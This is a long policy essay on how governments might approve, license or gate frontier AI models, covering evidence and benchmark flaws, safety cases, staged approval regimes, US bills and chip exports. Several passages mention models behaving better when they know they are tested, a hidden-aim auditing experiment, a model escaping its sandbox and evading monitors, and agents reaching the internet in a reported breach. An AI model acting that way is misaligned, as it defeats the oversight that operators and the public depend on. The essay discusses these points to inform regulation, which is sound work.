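A regulator that borrowed the usual drug-trial design would also get the burden of proof backwards. A company testing a pill has to show that it works, so it is hurt by a trial that is too small. But when the trial tests for danger, being too small helps the developer, because the result tends to be "no significant difference". The FDA addressed this problem in 2008 by asking makers of new diabetes drugs to show, before approval, that the upper end of the confidence interval for heart risk was below 1.8 times the risk in the comparison group. If an AI regulator set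 the same limit for help with a typical laboratory task, the models in the Hong trial would fail, since the interval reaches 2.62.

The trial also tested older models. Participants gained access to GPT-5 partway through, when it was released, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and warn against treating them as a worst-case estimate. If newer models are at least as helpful as older ones, the trial gives a rough minimum for today's risk, but a regulator needs to know the maximum.

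Repeating the trial for every release would take too long, but occasional large trials could show which quicker tests to trust. If models with higher benchmark scores consistently gave novices more help in the laboratory, regulators could accept the score in place of trial results, as they accept lower blood pressure as evidence that a drug prevents strokes.

### Faults in the tests themselves

Some of the cheap tests have serious faults. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that limit. A 50% success rate is also an odd standard for safety, since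 a patient attacker may need only one success in ten tries.

Audits have found errors in well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) corrected a set of difficult mathematics problems after finding errors in 42% of the wider collection. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI checked 138 problems that models often failed in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Neither benchmark tests safety, but similar faults in a safety test could make a dangerous model look safe, for example if a hacking test rejected attacks that would have worked.

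Models can also recognise when they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would. OpenAI now wants developers to track this, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

The earlier worked example of a gate assumed a test that catches 80% of dangerous models. We don't know whether real evaluations come close, because measuring a detection rate requires models already known to be dangerous. Researchers can build such models on purpose. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the only team without access to the weights and training data failed. That is a detection rate of 75%, but with four teams the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

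### Safety cases

Aircraft makers also have to rule out failures that are too rare to test for. The FAA wants catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers can't fly a new design for that long before selling it, so they test the parts and argue from how they fit together that the whole system meets the target.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given way. The operator writes the case and the regulator looks for flaws in it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Britain's railways adopted them in the 1990s.

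A case for continuing a training run might start with the claim that the model can't do serious damage outside the laboratory. Two further claims could support this: that the sandbox (the closed environment in which the model works) will contain it, and that if the model gets out, a monitor will raise the alarm and staff will stop the run in time. The evidence might come from attempts to break out of the sandbox and from drills with the monitor.

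Suppose the developer estimates that the sandbox fails in 1 run in 100 and the monitoring in 1 escape in 100. Multiplying the two gives a risk of 1 in 10,000. But a model that can break out may also be good at avoiding the monitor. If the monitoring fails in half of real escapes, the risk is 1 in 200.

In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason to doubt part of such an argument. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that superficial arguments often undermine reviews of safety cases, and that people can manipulate numerical confidence scores to look rigorous. It recommends recording every defeater and the reasons for dismissing it, so that reviewers can check them. One defeater for the monitoring claim above is that staff may see an alarm and carry on, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face breach.

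Anthropic published sketches of safety cases in 2024. It thought a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably out of reach, but said a safety case should ideally end in an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Any such limit would depend heavily on judgement, for the reasons Knight gave.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover containment, monitoring, checks on training data and tamper-proof records of what the models did but, as The Indian Express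 notes, not deployment inside or outside the company.

Under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alarm in time. That rule alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because staff had seen the alarm. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi calls the guidelines a big improvement but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. thezvi also worries about relying on a list of known risks.

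By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) had reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. OpenAI conducts this review itself, and the managers who can stop a run also want the model. The strength of a safety case as evidence depends on how well the person reviewing it looks for flaws.

### Is the science too young for a veto?

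One view is that a regulator shouldn't have a veto until the tests are better, because it would have to approve or refuse models based on scores that nobody can translate into risk. Its refusals would be close to arbitrary, and its approvals would reassure people more than the evidence justified. The broken benchmarks and the Hong trial's low statistical power support this view.

Supporters of a veto usually reply that drug testing was also immature when the FDA gained its veto in 1938, and that trial methods improved under it. A veto would also make developers pay for research, as it does drug companies. The Hong trial depended on grants, but a developer that needed a convincing result before release would have a strong reason to pay for a trial with 700 participants.

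But the history of drug regulation only partly supports the reply. Before 1962 the veto did not produce good evidence that drugs worked, because the law required evidence only of safety. When Congress also required evidence of effectiveness, it could insist on controlled trials because researchers already knew how to run them. British doctors had published a randomised trial of streptomycin, a tuberculosis drug, in 1948.

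The case for a veto over AI models is therefore strongest where usable tests already exist. Evaluators can attack a sandbox, try known ways around a model's refusals, measure its hacking ability and run larger versions of the Hong trial. A regulator could reasonably block a model that did badly on these tests or whose developer refused to run them. Requiring proof that the chance of catastrophe is below one in a million would be unreasonable, because no developer could honestly supply it today. Such a rule would either stop every release or reward the developers most willing to make up a number.

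## Approving models in stages

The FDA evaluates a new drug in stages. The company tests it on more and more people, and the agency can stop the trials at any point. An AI regulator could likewise accept weak evidence for a small step and demand better evidence for a big one. Two reports describe such a regime for frontier models in some detail. The Ada Lovelace Institute based its version on the FDA's rules for high-risk medical devices, while *Certified Safe* (2024) starts from how the FAA certifies aircraft.

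### Gates along the supply chain

The institute's plan covers a model from the data centre to the products that companies build on it. Before a large training run, the developer would have to notify the regulator and share information about the run, but it wouldn't need the regulator's consent. It would also have to document the model and its training data, test what the model can do and assess the risks.

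The main approval stage comes before the model goes on the market. An outside auditor must first examine the model, and the institute also wants regulators to consider a trial under real-world conditions. The developer also submits a list of the modifications it plans or can foresee, similar to the change control plan for a medical device. The regulator then decides whether the developer has shown that the model is safe enough.

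Agencies that already supervise a sector would also have to approve some uses of a model there, and they would scrutinize riskier uses more closely. In the earlier example, three companies sell one model as a chatbot, a sleep app and a mole checker. Under the institute's plan, none of the three could go on sale until the model had passed the main gate, and the mole checker would also need its own approval.

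After release, developers and deployers would report incidents, including near misses. Developers, deployers and companies that host models for others would have to restrict or withdraw a model that turned out to be harmful.

Much of this comes from the FDA. The developer bears the burden of proof, the regulator can demand the underlying data, and newer and riskier products get more scrutiny. But the FDA judges a medical device for a narrow purpose, while a general-purpose model has many uses. The institute admits that a copy of the FDA's process could miss unexpected abilities and risks to society, so it adds exploratory tests and heavier monitoring. Its proposal also relies more on outside auditors, partly because the institute worries that a regulator would otherwise depend on the industry for expertise.

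The plan is vague about what a model must do to pass. The institute says that defining the requirements will take significant work, and the difficulties with evidence described in the previous section suggest that this is most of the work the plan involves. The institute also suggests lighter rules for smaller companies with fewer users, because compliance costs could drive them out of the market. That makes sense for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, since the harm grows with the number of users, but much less sense for a model that could help with a biological weapon, since a single user may be enough to cause the harm.

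The plan's other weakness is that the regulator can't refuse a training run. It would know that a dangerous model was being developed, but it would have to rely on the developer to keep the model secure until the main approval gate.

### One model through "Certified Safe"

*Certified Safe* would require approval before training and again before release. Suppose a developer plans to train a model called Rowan with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, and the law applies above 10²⁶. The stages in this example come from the report, but the figures and results are invented. At the chip speed and rental price used earlier, the run would take 150,000 chips about 77 days and cost about $556 million.

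The developer first consults the regulator, while the plan is still easy to change. It then applies for a Training Authorization. The application describes Rowan, gives a timetable for the run and forecasts how capable the model will be at each stage of training. On a set of 100 hacking tasks, the developer expects Rowan to solve 15 after a quarter of the run, 30 at the halfway point, 42 after three quarters and 50 at the end. The developer and regulator also agree on security measures, such as keeping the weights on machines that can't reach the internet, and inspectors check that these are in place. Training can't start until the regulator approves it. This is stricter than the rule for human drug trials, which can start if the FDA doesn't respond.

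The regulator monitors the run. At the halfway point Rowan solves 31 of the tasks, close to the forecast, but after three quarters it solves 58, when the forecast was 42. Rowan's authorisation requires a pause if a result is more than 10 tasks above the forecast, so the developer pauses the run while inspectors check whether the test environment could hold a stronger hacker than anyone had planned for. *Certified Safe* recommends estimating capabilities at checkpoints to learn how predictable and manageable progress is. A surprise at one checkpoint is also a reason to distrust the developer's other forecasts.

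During training, the regulator and developer also prepare for release. The regulator writes a document called the Certification Basis, which lists the requirements Rowan must meet, and the developer plans experiments to show that Rowan meets each one. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator verifies the results. Rowan's Certification Basis might look like this.

| Requirement | Experiment | Result |
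|---|---|---|
| **No usable help with making a dangerous virus** | 20 virologists each spend 100 hours trying to get past the safeguards | None succeeds |
| **In a chat window, the filters stop at least 95% of requests for help with hacking** | 400 requests written by outside hackers | 97%, a pass |
| **With software for running code, the filters stop at least 95% of hacking attempts** | 400 attempts by the same hackers | 81%, a fail |

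The regulator issues a "deployment card" that allows the developer to offer Rowan in a chat window but not to connect it to software for running code. The developer can improve the filters, repeat the failed experiment and ask for a card that permits more uses. The card is stricter than a drug's label because it sets the legal conditions for deployment, whereas doctors may depart from a label.

The card comes with "instructions for continued safety", modelled on the maintenance instructions an aircraft maker must supply with a new design. Rowan's developer might have to log suspicious requests, update the filters when someone gets around them and keep guarding the weights.

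### How far the aviation model carries over

The report praises the FAA's safety record. American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, despite more than ten million flights a year. The record is still impressive after a collision over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, but it doesn't include the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The FAA had certified the plane after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own staff, and Boeing had not made clear how strongly new software could push the nose down. A regulator that writes requirements together with an AI developer runs the same risk, because the developer knows far more about the model.

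Agreeing on the requirements during training saves time, since the developer has to wait for the run to finish anyway. But Rowan's developer will have spent much of its $556 million before it learns exactly what it must show, so Henry and Ottaviani's case for fixing the standard in advance applies here too. The FAA partly solves this problem by publishing general standards for all aircraft of a given kind and adding special conditions only for features that those standards don't cover. An AI regulator could do the same once it had general standards, but nobody has written any yet.

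*Certified Safe* says the main challenges include writing a specific and complete list of requirements and finding reliable experiments to test them. It also warns that a threshold based on computing power may cover safe models, and that the overhead could slow American companies down. Its most urgent recommendations are to improve evaluations, start defining the requirements a model must meet before release, and get better at tracking large amounts of computing. The regime it proposes would therefore need several years of preparation.

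Another challenge is that a developer may use a model without permission, most easily inside its own offices. Once Rowan is trained, the developer's engineers would like to use it for coding, even before it has a deployment card. An inspector who visits only occasionally may not notice. The report recommends stronger whistleblower protection, which would help if staff objected to the unapproved use.

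The report also says that the way developers build models fits well with an approval process. That claim was more convincing in 2024 than it is now, because the report's stages are built around one big training run with a clear end. Developers now put a great deal of effort into tuning, and may tune the same base model many times. Unless each round of tuning counts as a new run, Rowan could become much more capable after the last checkpoint.

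### Five American proposals

The American proposals of late 2026 concentrate on finished models rather than training runs. An earlier bill, described in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025), proposed a programme at the Department of Energy to collect evidence on the risks of advanced AI, including loss of control. Developers would have to submit information and could not deploy a model until they had met the programme's requirements.

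Three newer bills would put a regulator in the Commerce Department. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for the newsletter Transformer. They find that the bills share a structure in which the regulator sets up evaluations of advanced models and the government can block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, seven weeks after publishing the 269-page draft it came from. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, but Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. On the same day, Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. They announced the draft text on 2 December, according to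 Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act a day later.

There are also two private drafts. In September, senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill whose terms leaked to Reuters. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises what aides and lobbyists said about it. Thune and Cruz lose control of the Senate and its Commerce Committee in January, so the draft may not survive in that form. In October, Politico obtained the second draft, which Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress.

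| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Covered developers** | Those with advanced models | Those with frontier models | Those with frontier models, with more duties for bigger firms | Those with the most advanced models | Those with big models and high AI revenue or research spending |
| **Who tests** | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations | In dispute in September | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
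| **Standard to be met** | The regulator's approval | Safety standards set by the government | No binding federal standard | A duty to design against catastrophic risks | No imminent danger of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage |
| **Who can block** | The government, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary | The government | The government, subject to challenge in court | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
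| **Before which stage** | Release | Internal use and release, with most rules starting after 18 months | Release, with reports on risks from internal use | Release | Release or use |
| **State law** | Stronger laws stay | Stronger laws stay | Stronger laws stay | Overridden | Overridden on disclosure, audits and incident reports |

Hashim and colleagues give a start date only for SAFE, which they consider the strongest of the three bills. They describe FRONTIER as the least prescriptive, but the July version includes fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). Developers would have to publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by its release and tell the government about critical safety incidents.

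### What happens if the regulator does nothing

Under MONITOR, a developer can't release a model until it is approved. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime, although it covers models and not companies. A separate framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal would require a charter for each AI company and approval for high-risk systems (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Under the Senate draft and Anthropic's, a developer may release a model unless someone blocks it. FRONTIER is closer to this approach, since it has no federal standard that a model must meet before release. SAFE is closer to MONITOR, because the government first tests each model against its own standards.

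The American AI Security Act combines the two approaches. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a new or substantially modified model. The NSA would have 30 days, plus another 30 if needed, to test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline.

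The choice between requiring consent and treating silence as consent matters most when the regulator is overworked. Suppose developers submit 48 versions a year and the regulator has enough staff to review 36. If every release needs consent, 12 versions are still waiting at the end of the year, and the queue grows each year. If silence counts as consent, 12 versions go out without a finished review. Developers will complain about a queue, so a consent rule creates pressure to hire more reviewers. Nobody has the same reason to complain about an unfinished review until something goes wrong.

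Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market under a rule that counted a regulator's silence as consent, but only because she kept objecting in time. The deadline in Gottheimer's bill protects developers from an agency that never answers, which matters because a government could use delay to punish a company. A compromise might be to let silence count as consent for small updates to an approved model, but not for a model much more capable than anything already on the market.

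### An agency or a judge

Anthropic's draft bill would make it hard for the government to block a model. BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. It would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or severe injury for more than 50 people. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other federal agency could halt the model on its own authority.

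The Senate draft would let the government block a release, and the company would have to sue to get the block lifted. Anthropic's draft instead requires the government to sue, and the model can stay in use until the judge agrees.

The main problem with Anthropic's approach is probably the difficulty of proving risk, not speed. Federal judges can issue a temporary order within a day, but nobody can reliably estimate the chance of the disasters that the draft lists. A regulator with the FDA's powers could refuse a model because the developer's evidence was too weak, whereas under Anthropic's draft, weak evidence would usually mean that the release goes ahead. Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents the leading laboratories have disclosed has caused damage on the scale of the draft's threshold. The threshold might still be met in advance, but a judge would have little to compare a new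 case with.

Anthropic has some reason to want a judge involved when an agency stops a model, because an agency that can stop one without proving much can also stop one for political reasons. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had done, but weaker than FRONTIER.

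A court could check for abuse by the agency without requiring proof of an imminent disaster. For example, the law could let the agency block a model for 30 days on its own. After that, it would have to show a judge that the developer had failed a published test or refused to run one. Judges are much better at deciding whether that happened than at estimating the probability of a pandemic.

### Government testers or private ones

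SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would test models before internal use or release. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely instead on independent verification organisations, which are government-recognised private bodies that test or audit developers. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a Commerce Department official would license and oversee them. Testers could work inside the companies whether they are public or private. Schiff (2026) wrote in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, that placing truly independent monitors inside the companies was one of the most promising ideas he had heard.

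It helps to have evaluators inside the company because much of what matters happens before a model is finished. An evaluator working at OpenAI in June might have heard that agents under test were reaching the internet. American regulators have stationed examiners inside big banks for decades for much the same reason. But evaluators or examiners who work alongside a company's staff for years may start to adopt the staff's views, so regulators need to rotate them.

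Private organisations can hire faster than a government and pay more. Several of them could also develop competing tests, which is useful while the science is young. But letting the developer choose who tests its models is dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies select. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The evaluator would still have a reason to be lenient, because a developer that disliked a report could hire someone else the next year.

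An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, economists led by Esther Duflo had auditors assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. This made the auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. Congress could write similar rules into a bill that uses verification organisations, though there may be too few competent AI evaluators for random assignment to work well at first.

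The government may have to keep running some tests itself. Gottheimer argues that outside organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. A private body can test whether a model refuses to help with a nuclear weapon, but it needs classified knowledge to judge whether an answer would have worked. The government should probably run the classified tests and check a sample of the rest. In the Senate talks, Klobuchar has said that any agreement must make developers work with government experts to test and verify their models.

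### Release only, or internal use as well

MONITOR requires approval only before release, so a developer could use a model internally for months without approval. FRONTIER would at least require large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use. SAFE would have evaluators test a model before the developer deploys it internally.

The Hugging Face breach shows why the exact wording matters. MONITOR's gate would not have applied to OpenAI's unreleased prototype. SAFE's might not have either, because the agents were taking part in a test, and a rule that requires testing before internal deployment has to allow the tests. Embedded evaluators might still have noticed the problem. In *Certified Safe*, the Training Authorization stage comes closest to dealing with it, since inspectors would check the developer's security before the model existed.

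If approval also covered internal use, reviewing every model version would slow down research, including safety research, because developers try out many versions that they never release. A regulator could limit this delay by reviewing only the first internal use of a model that is clearly more capable than the last one it examined, or by approving the developer's containment and monitoring once for a series of similar models.

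### Limits on how fast capabilities grow

Approval requires reviewing models one at a time, which becomes harder as AI systems do more of the research on their successors. A regulator that takes two months to review a model can keep up with a developer that produces a new one every six months. But if the developer's models start producing a better model every month, the regulator falls behind, and the model under review may already have helped build the next two.

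SAFE is meant to deal with this directly. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would allow CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require a set level of meaningful human oversight, and they conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

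The draft lets CAISI choose the limits. For example, CAISI might allow the time horizon of a developer's best model, as measured by METR, to double at most every six months. A developer that had a model with a four-hour horizon at the start of January would then be allowed an eight-hour model by July. If a training run unexpectedly produced a 12-hour model in April, the developer would have to keep it locked away until about the middle of October.

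Approving models in stages would give testers time to find what each step changed. But it needs a measure of capability that people trust, and frontier models have already reached the limit of METR's measure. A limit on inputs, such as the computing power a developer spends on research, would be easier to check but would weaken as methods improved, just as computing thresholds do. A rule on human oversight could become a formality if one engineer had to approve hundreds of changes proposed by an AI system each day.

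Other bills would only collect information. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) relays a Politico report that the revised FRONTIER Act adds disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models. A Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems do AI research. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support international work on tools for pacing such research. The monitoring would be useful even to people who want binding limits, because CAISI can't enforce a limit on something it doesn't measure.

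### The 18-month wait

Hashim and colleagues see delay as SAFE's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, or in December 2028 if it became law in June 2027. By then, a developer working at OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 pace would have released two to four new main models.

The wait allows time to hire evaluators and write the standards that models must meet. The EU had to postpone its high-risk rules because it lacked such standards. But some parts of SAFE don't depend on standards. Developers could start reporting incidents within weeks, and evaluators could begin watching tests before they had any authority to fail a model. Starting these parts early would also make the emergency power more useful. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety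 Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes that power as targeted at models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Until evaluators are in place, the Secretary would largely depend on developers to report that a model poses such a danger.

### Prospects

Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate and at least 259 in the House, by Lau and colleagues' count. If every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. President Trump could then veto it, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted.

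## Licensing the developer instead of the model

A regulator could examine the developer rather than every model, much as examiners do with a bank, and license companies that pass to train frontier models, store their weights or sell access to them. A licensed company could then release models without seeking approval for each one.

### What an examiner would look at

An examiner would probably start with security, checking who inside the company can copy the weights and how hard it would be for an outsider to steal them. The examiner would probably look at management next. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's on-call staff saw an alarm and let the evaluation continue. Without testing the model, an examiner can find out who has the authority to stop a run and whether that person is told about alarms.

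The staff also have to be competent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a reactor's control-room operators individually, after a written exam and a test that can include a simulator. Nobody has written a comparable exam for people who evaluate AI models. A developer also needs capital because it may have to pay for harm it causes, and because somebody has to guard the weights if it goes bankrupt. A public receiver takes over when a bank fails, but a bankrupt developer's creditors may want to sell its weights.

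Licensing developers greatly reduces the number of reviews. In the earlier example, developers submitted 48 versions a year to a regulator that could review 36. If six developers produce those versions and the regulator examines each developer twice a year, it has 12 examinations to do, even if the number of versions doubles. A licence can also cover prototypes that the developer never means to release, like the one in the Hugging Face breach. It is much easier to tell whether two models come from the same company than whether they are the same model.

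An examiner who is satisfied with a company may still know very little about its latest model. In 2017 the FDA tried to get around this problem with medical software. It chose nine companies, including Apple and Fitbit, for a pilot called Pre-Cert, in which it would assess each company's general quality and then review its products more lightly. The FDA ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that it couldn't put the approach into practice under its existing legal powers, so the pilot didn't establish whether good companies reliably make good software.

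A regulator may also hesitate to revoke a licence, because closing a developer would hurt any hospitals and banks that rely on its models. Bank regulators have milder penalties. In 2018, after Wells Fargo's staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing until it improved its management, and kept the limit for seven years. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer keep selling its current models but forbid it to train a more capable one.

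### The licensing proposals of 2023

In testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests of whether models had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves onto other computers.

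Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, testified beside him. Marcus also wanted a new agency, but his main comparison was with the FDA. He asked for a safety review before wide release, a form of product approval. He also wanted the agency to be able to monitor systems after release and recall them. The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, preferred to regulate risky uses and doubted that a new agency was necessary.

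Nine days later Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which proposed separate licences for the developers of highly capable models and for the data centres that run them. A licensed developer would have to tell the government about large training runs in advance, assess the risks and test the model before release. It could then deploy the model only in a licensed data centre, whose operator would have to know its customers, as a bank does. This would give a second company a legal reason to look for suspicious work. Microsoft trained models and ran one of the world's largest cloud businesses, so it was well placed to get both licences.

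In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, released a one-page framework under which an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep its licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting incidents. People harmed by a model could sue the company.

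Congress enacted none of these proposals. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for reports from developers but did not require licences. In 2025 Blumenthal and Hawley proposed an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy instead. Altman told another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. He was rejecting approval of models, which differs slightly from what he had asked for in 2023, but he had also stopped campaigning for a licensing agency. The proposals had also left the hardest job, deciding what standards a company must meet, to a proposed agency.

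### A national charter for AI companies

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, released an outline for a National AI Charter Act on 1 October 2026. Every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States, and the government would shut down companies that refused the terms or endangered the public, according to her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026). Jayapal has not introduced a bill, although Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* treats the outline as one.

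Broadband Breakfast reports that the plan would require Congress to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, while a new National AI Charter Authority would decide on smaller ones. Every charter would need reapproval after ten years. Each company's board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and an independent chief safety officer would report to the board. High-risk models would also need their own approval before release, by passing tests in isolated government facilities.

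Executives would sign safety and compliance certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury. Chief executives of American public companies have certified their financial reports in a similar way since 2002. Perjury means swearing to something one doesn't believe, so an executive who honestly misjudged a model would not be guilty of it. The certifications would mainly push executives to demand written assurances from their staff, and might make some less willing to look for bad news. Jayapal's article, The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), partly addresses these weaknesses by adding possible criminal consequences for "reckless or repeated offenses".

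Under Rep. Jayapal's proposal, a chartered company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, compares this with the separation of commercial from investment banking after the crash of 1929. When asked on 1 December, Jayapal said Amazon Web Services would have to choose between its cloud infrastructure and its AI systems and sell the other. Google, which trains its Gemini models on its own chips in its own data centres, would presumably face the same choice.

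Jayapal wants the split to stop chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them. The split could also help with safety, because every large training run would take place on another company's machines, and that company might notice something wrong. But developers would have to trust somebody else to guard the building where their weights are stored.

The comparison with bank charters doesn't hold for the largest companies. The Comptroller of the Currency, not Congress, grants national bank charters, and those charters don't expire. Congress did charter individual banks early in American history. It gave the First Bank of the United States a 20-year charter in 1791 and refused, by one vote in each chamber, to renew it in 1811. President Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the Second Bank in 1832, and the veto became a central issue in that year's election. These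 fights were much more about whether a powerful national bank should exist than about whether the bank was sound. A large AI developer could expect similar treatment whenever its charter came up for renewal. Ten years is also a very long time in AI, so inspections and certifications would have to catch most problems between renewals.

Broadband Breakfast points out that the framework doesn't define "AI company" or explain how the restrictions would apply to particular corporate structures. The definition matters because a chartered company could not own businesses in retail, banking or pharmaceuticals, or take part in search or social media. If a bank that trains its own fraud detector counts as an AI company, it might have to give up either the detector or its banking business.

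The limits on models are vague too. Jayapal writes that the system would ban companies from deploying models with catastrophic risks, including "any scenario" in which AI could facilitate crime. Read literally, the ban would cover almost every chatbot, since a chatbot that writes good business letters can also write fraudulent ones.

### Who gets the chips

American companies already need government licences to export advanced AI chips. A company that wants to sell or re-export the chips applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. Under a 1995 executive order, the departments of State, Defense and Energy may also review the application. If they disagree with BIS, the dispute can go up through a series of committees to the president. The whole process is supposed to take no more than 90 days.

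An export licence covers particular transactions, so it is narrower than a bank charter. But the decision to grant one depends mostly on who will receive the chips and how they will use them. Officials therefore have to judge an organisation, as they would when licensing a developer.

The most disputed decisions concern the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. Lau and colleagues recount that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. President Trump said the government would take 25% of the proceeds. In November 2026, the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records showing that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba,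 both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. A New York Times investigation found that the department had also approved buyers with ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military.

Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese developers would otherwise buy from Huawei and help it catch up with Nvidia. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. So the records are evidence of whom the government was willing to approve, but not of any damage from the approvals.

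### Renting chips abroad

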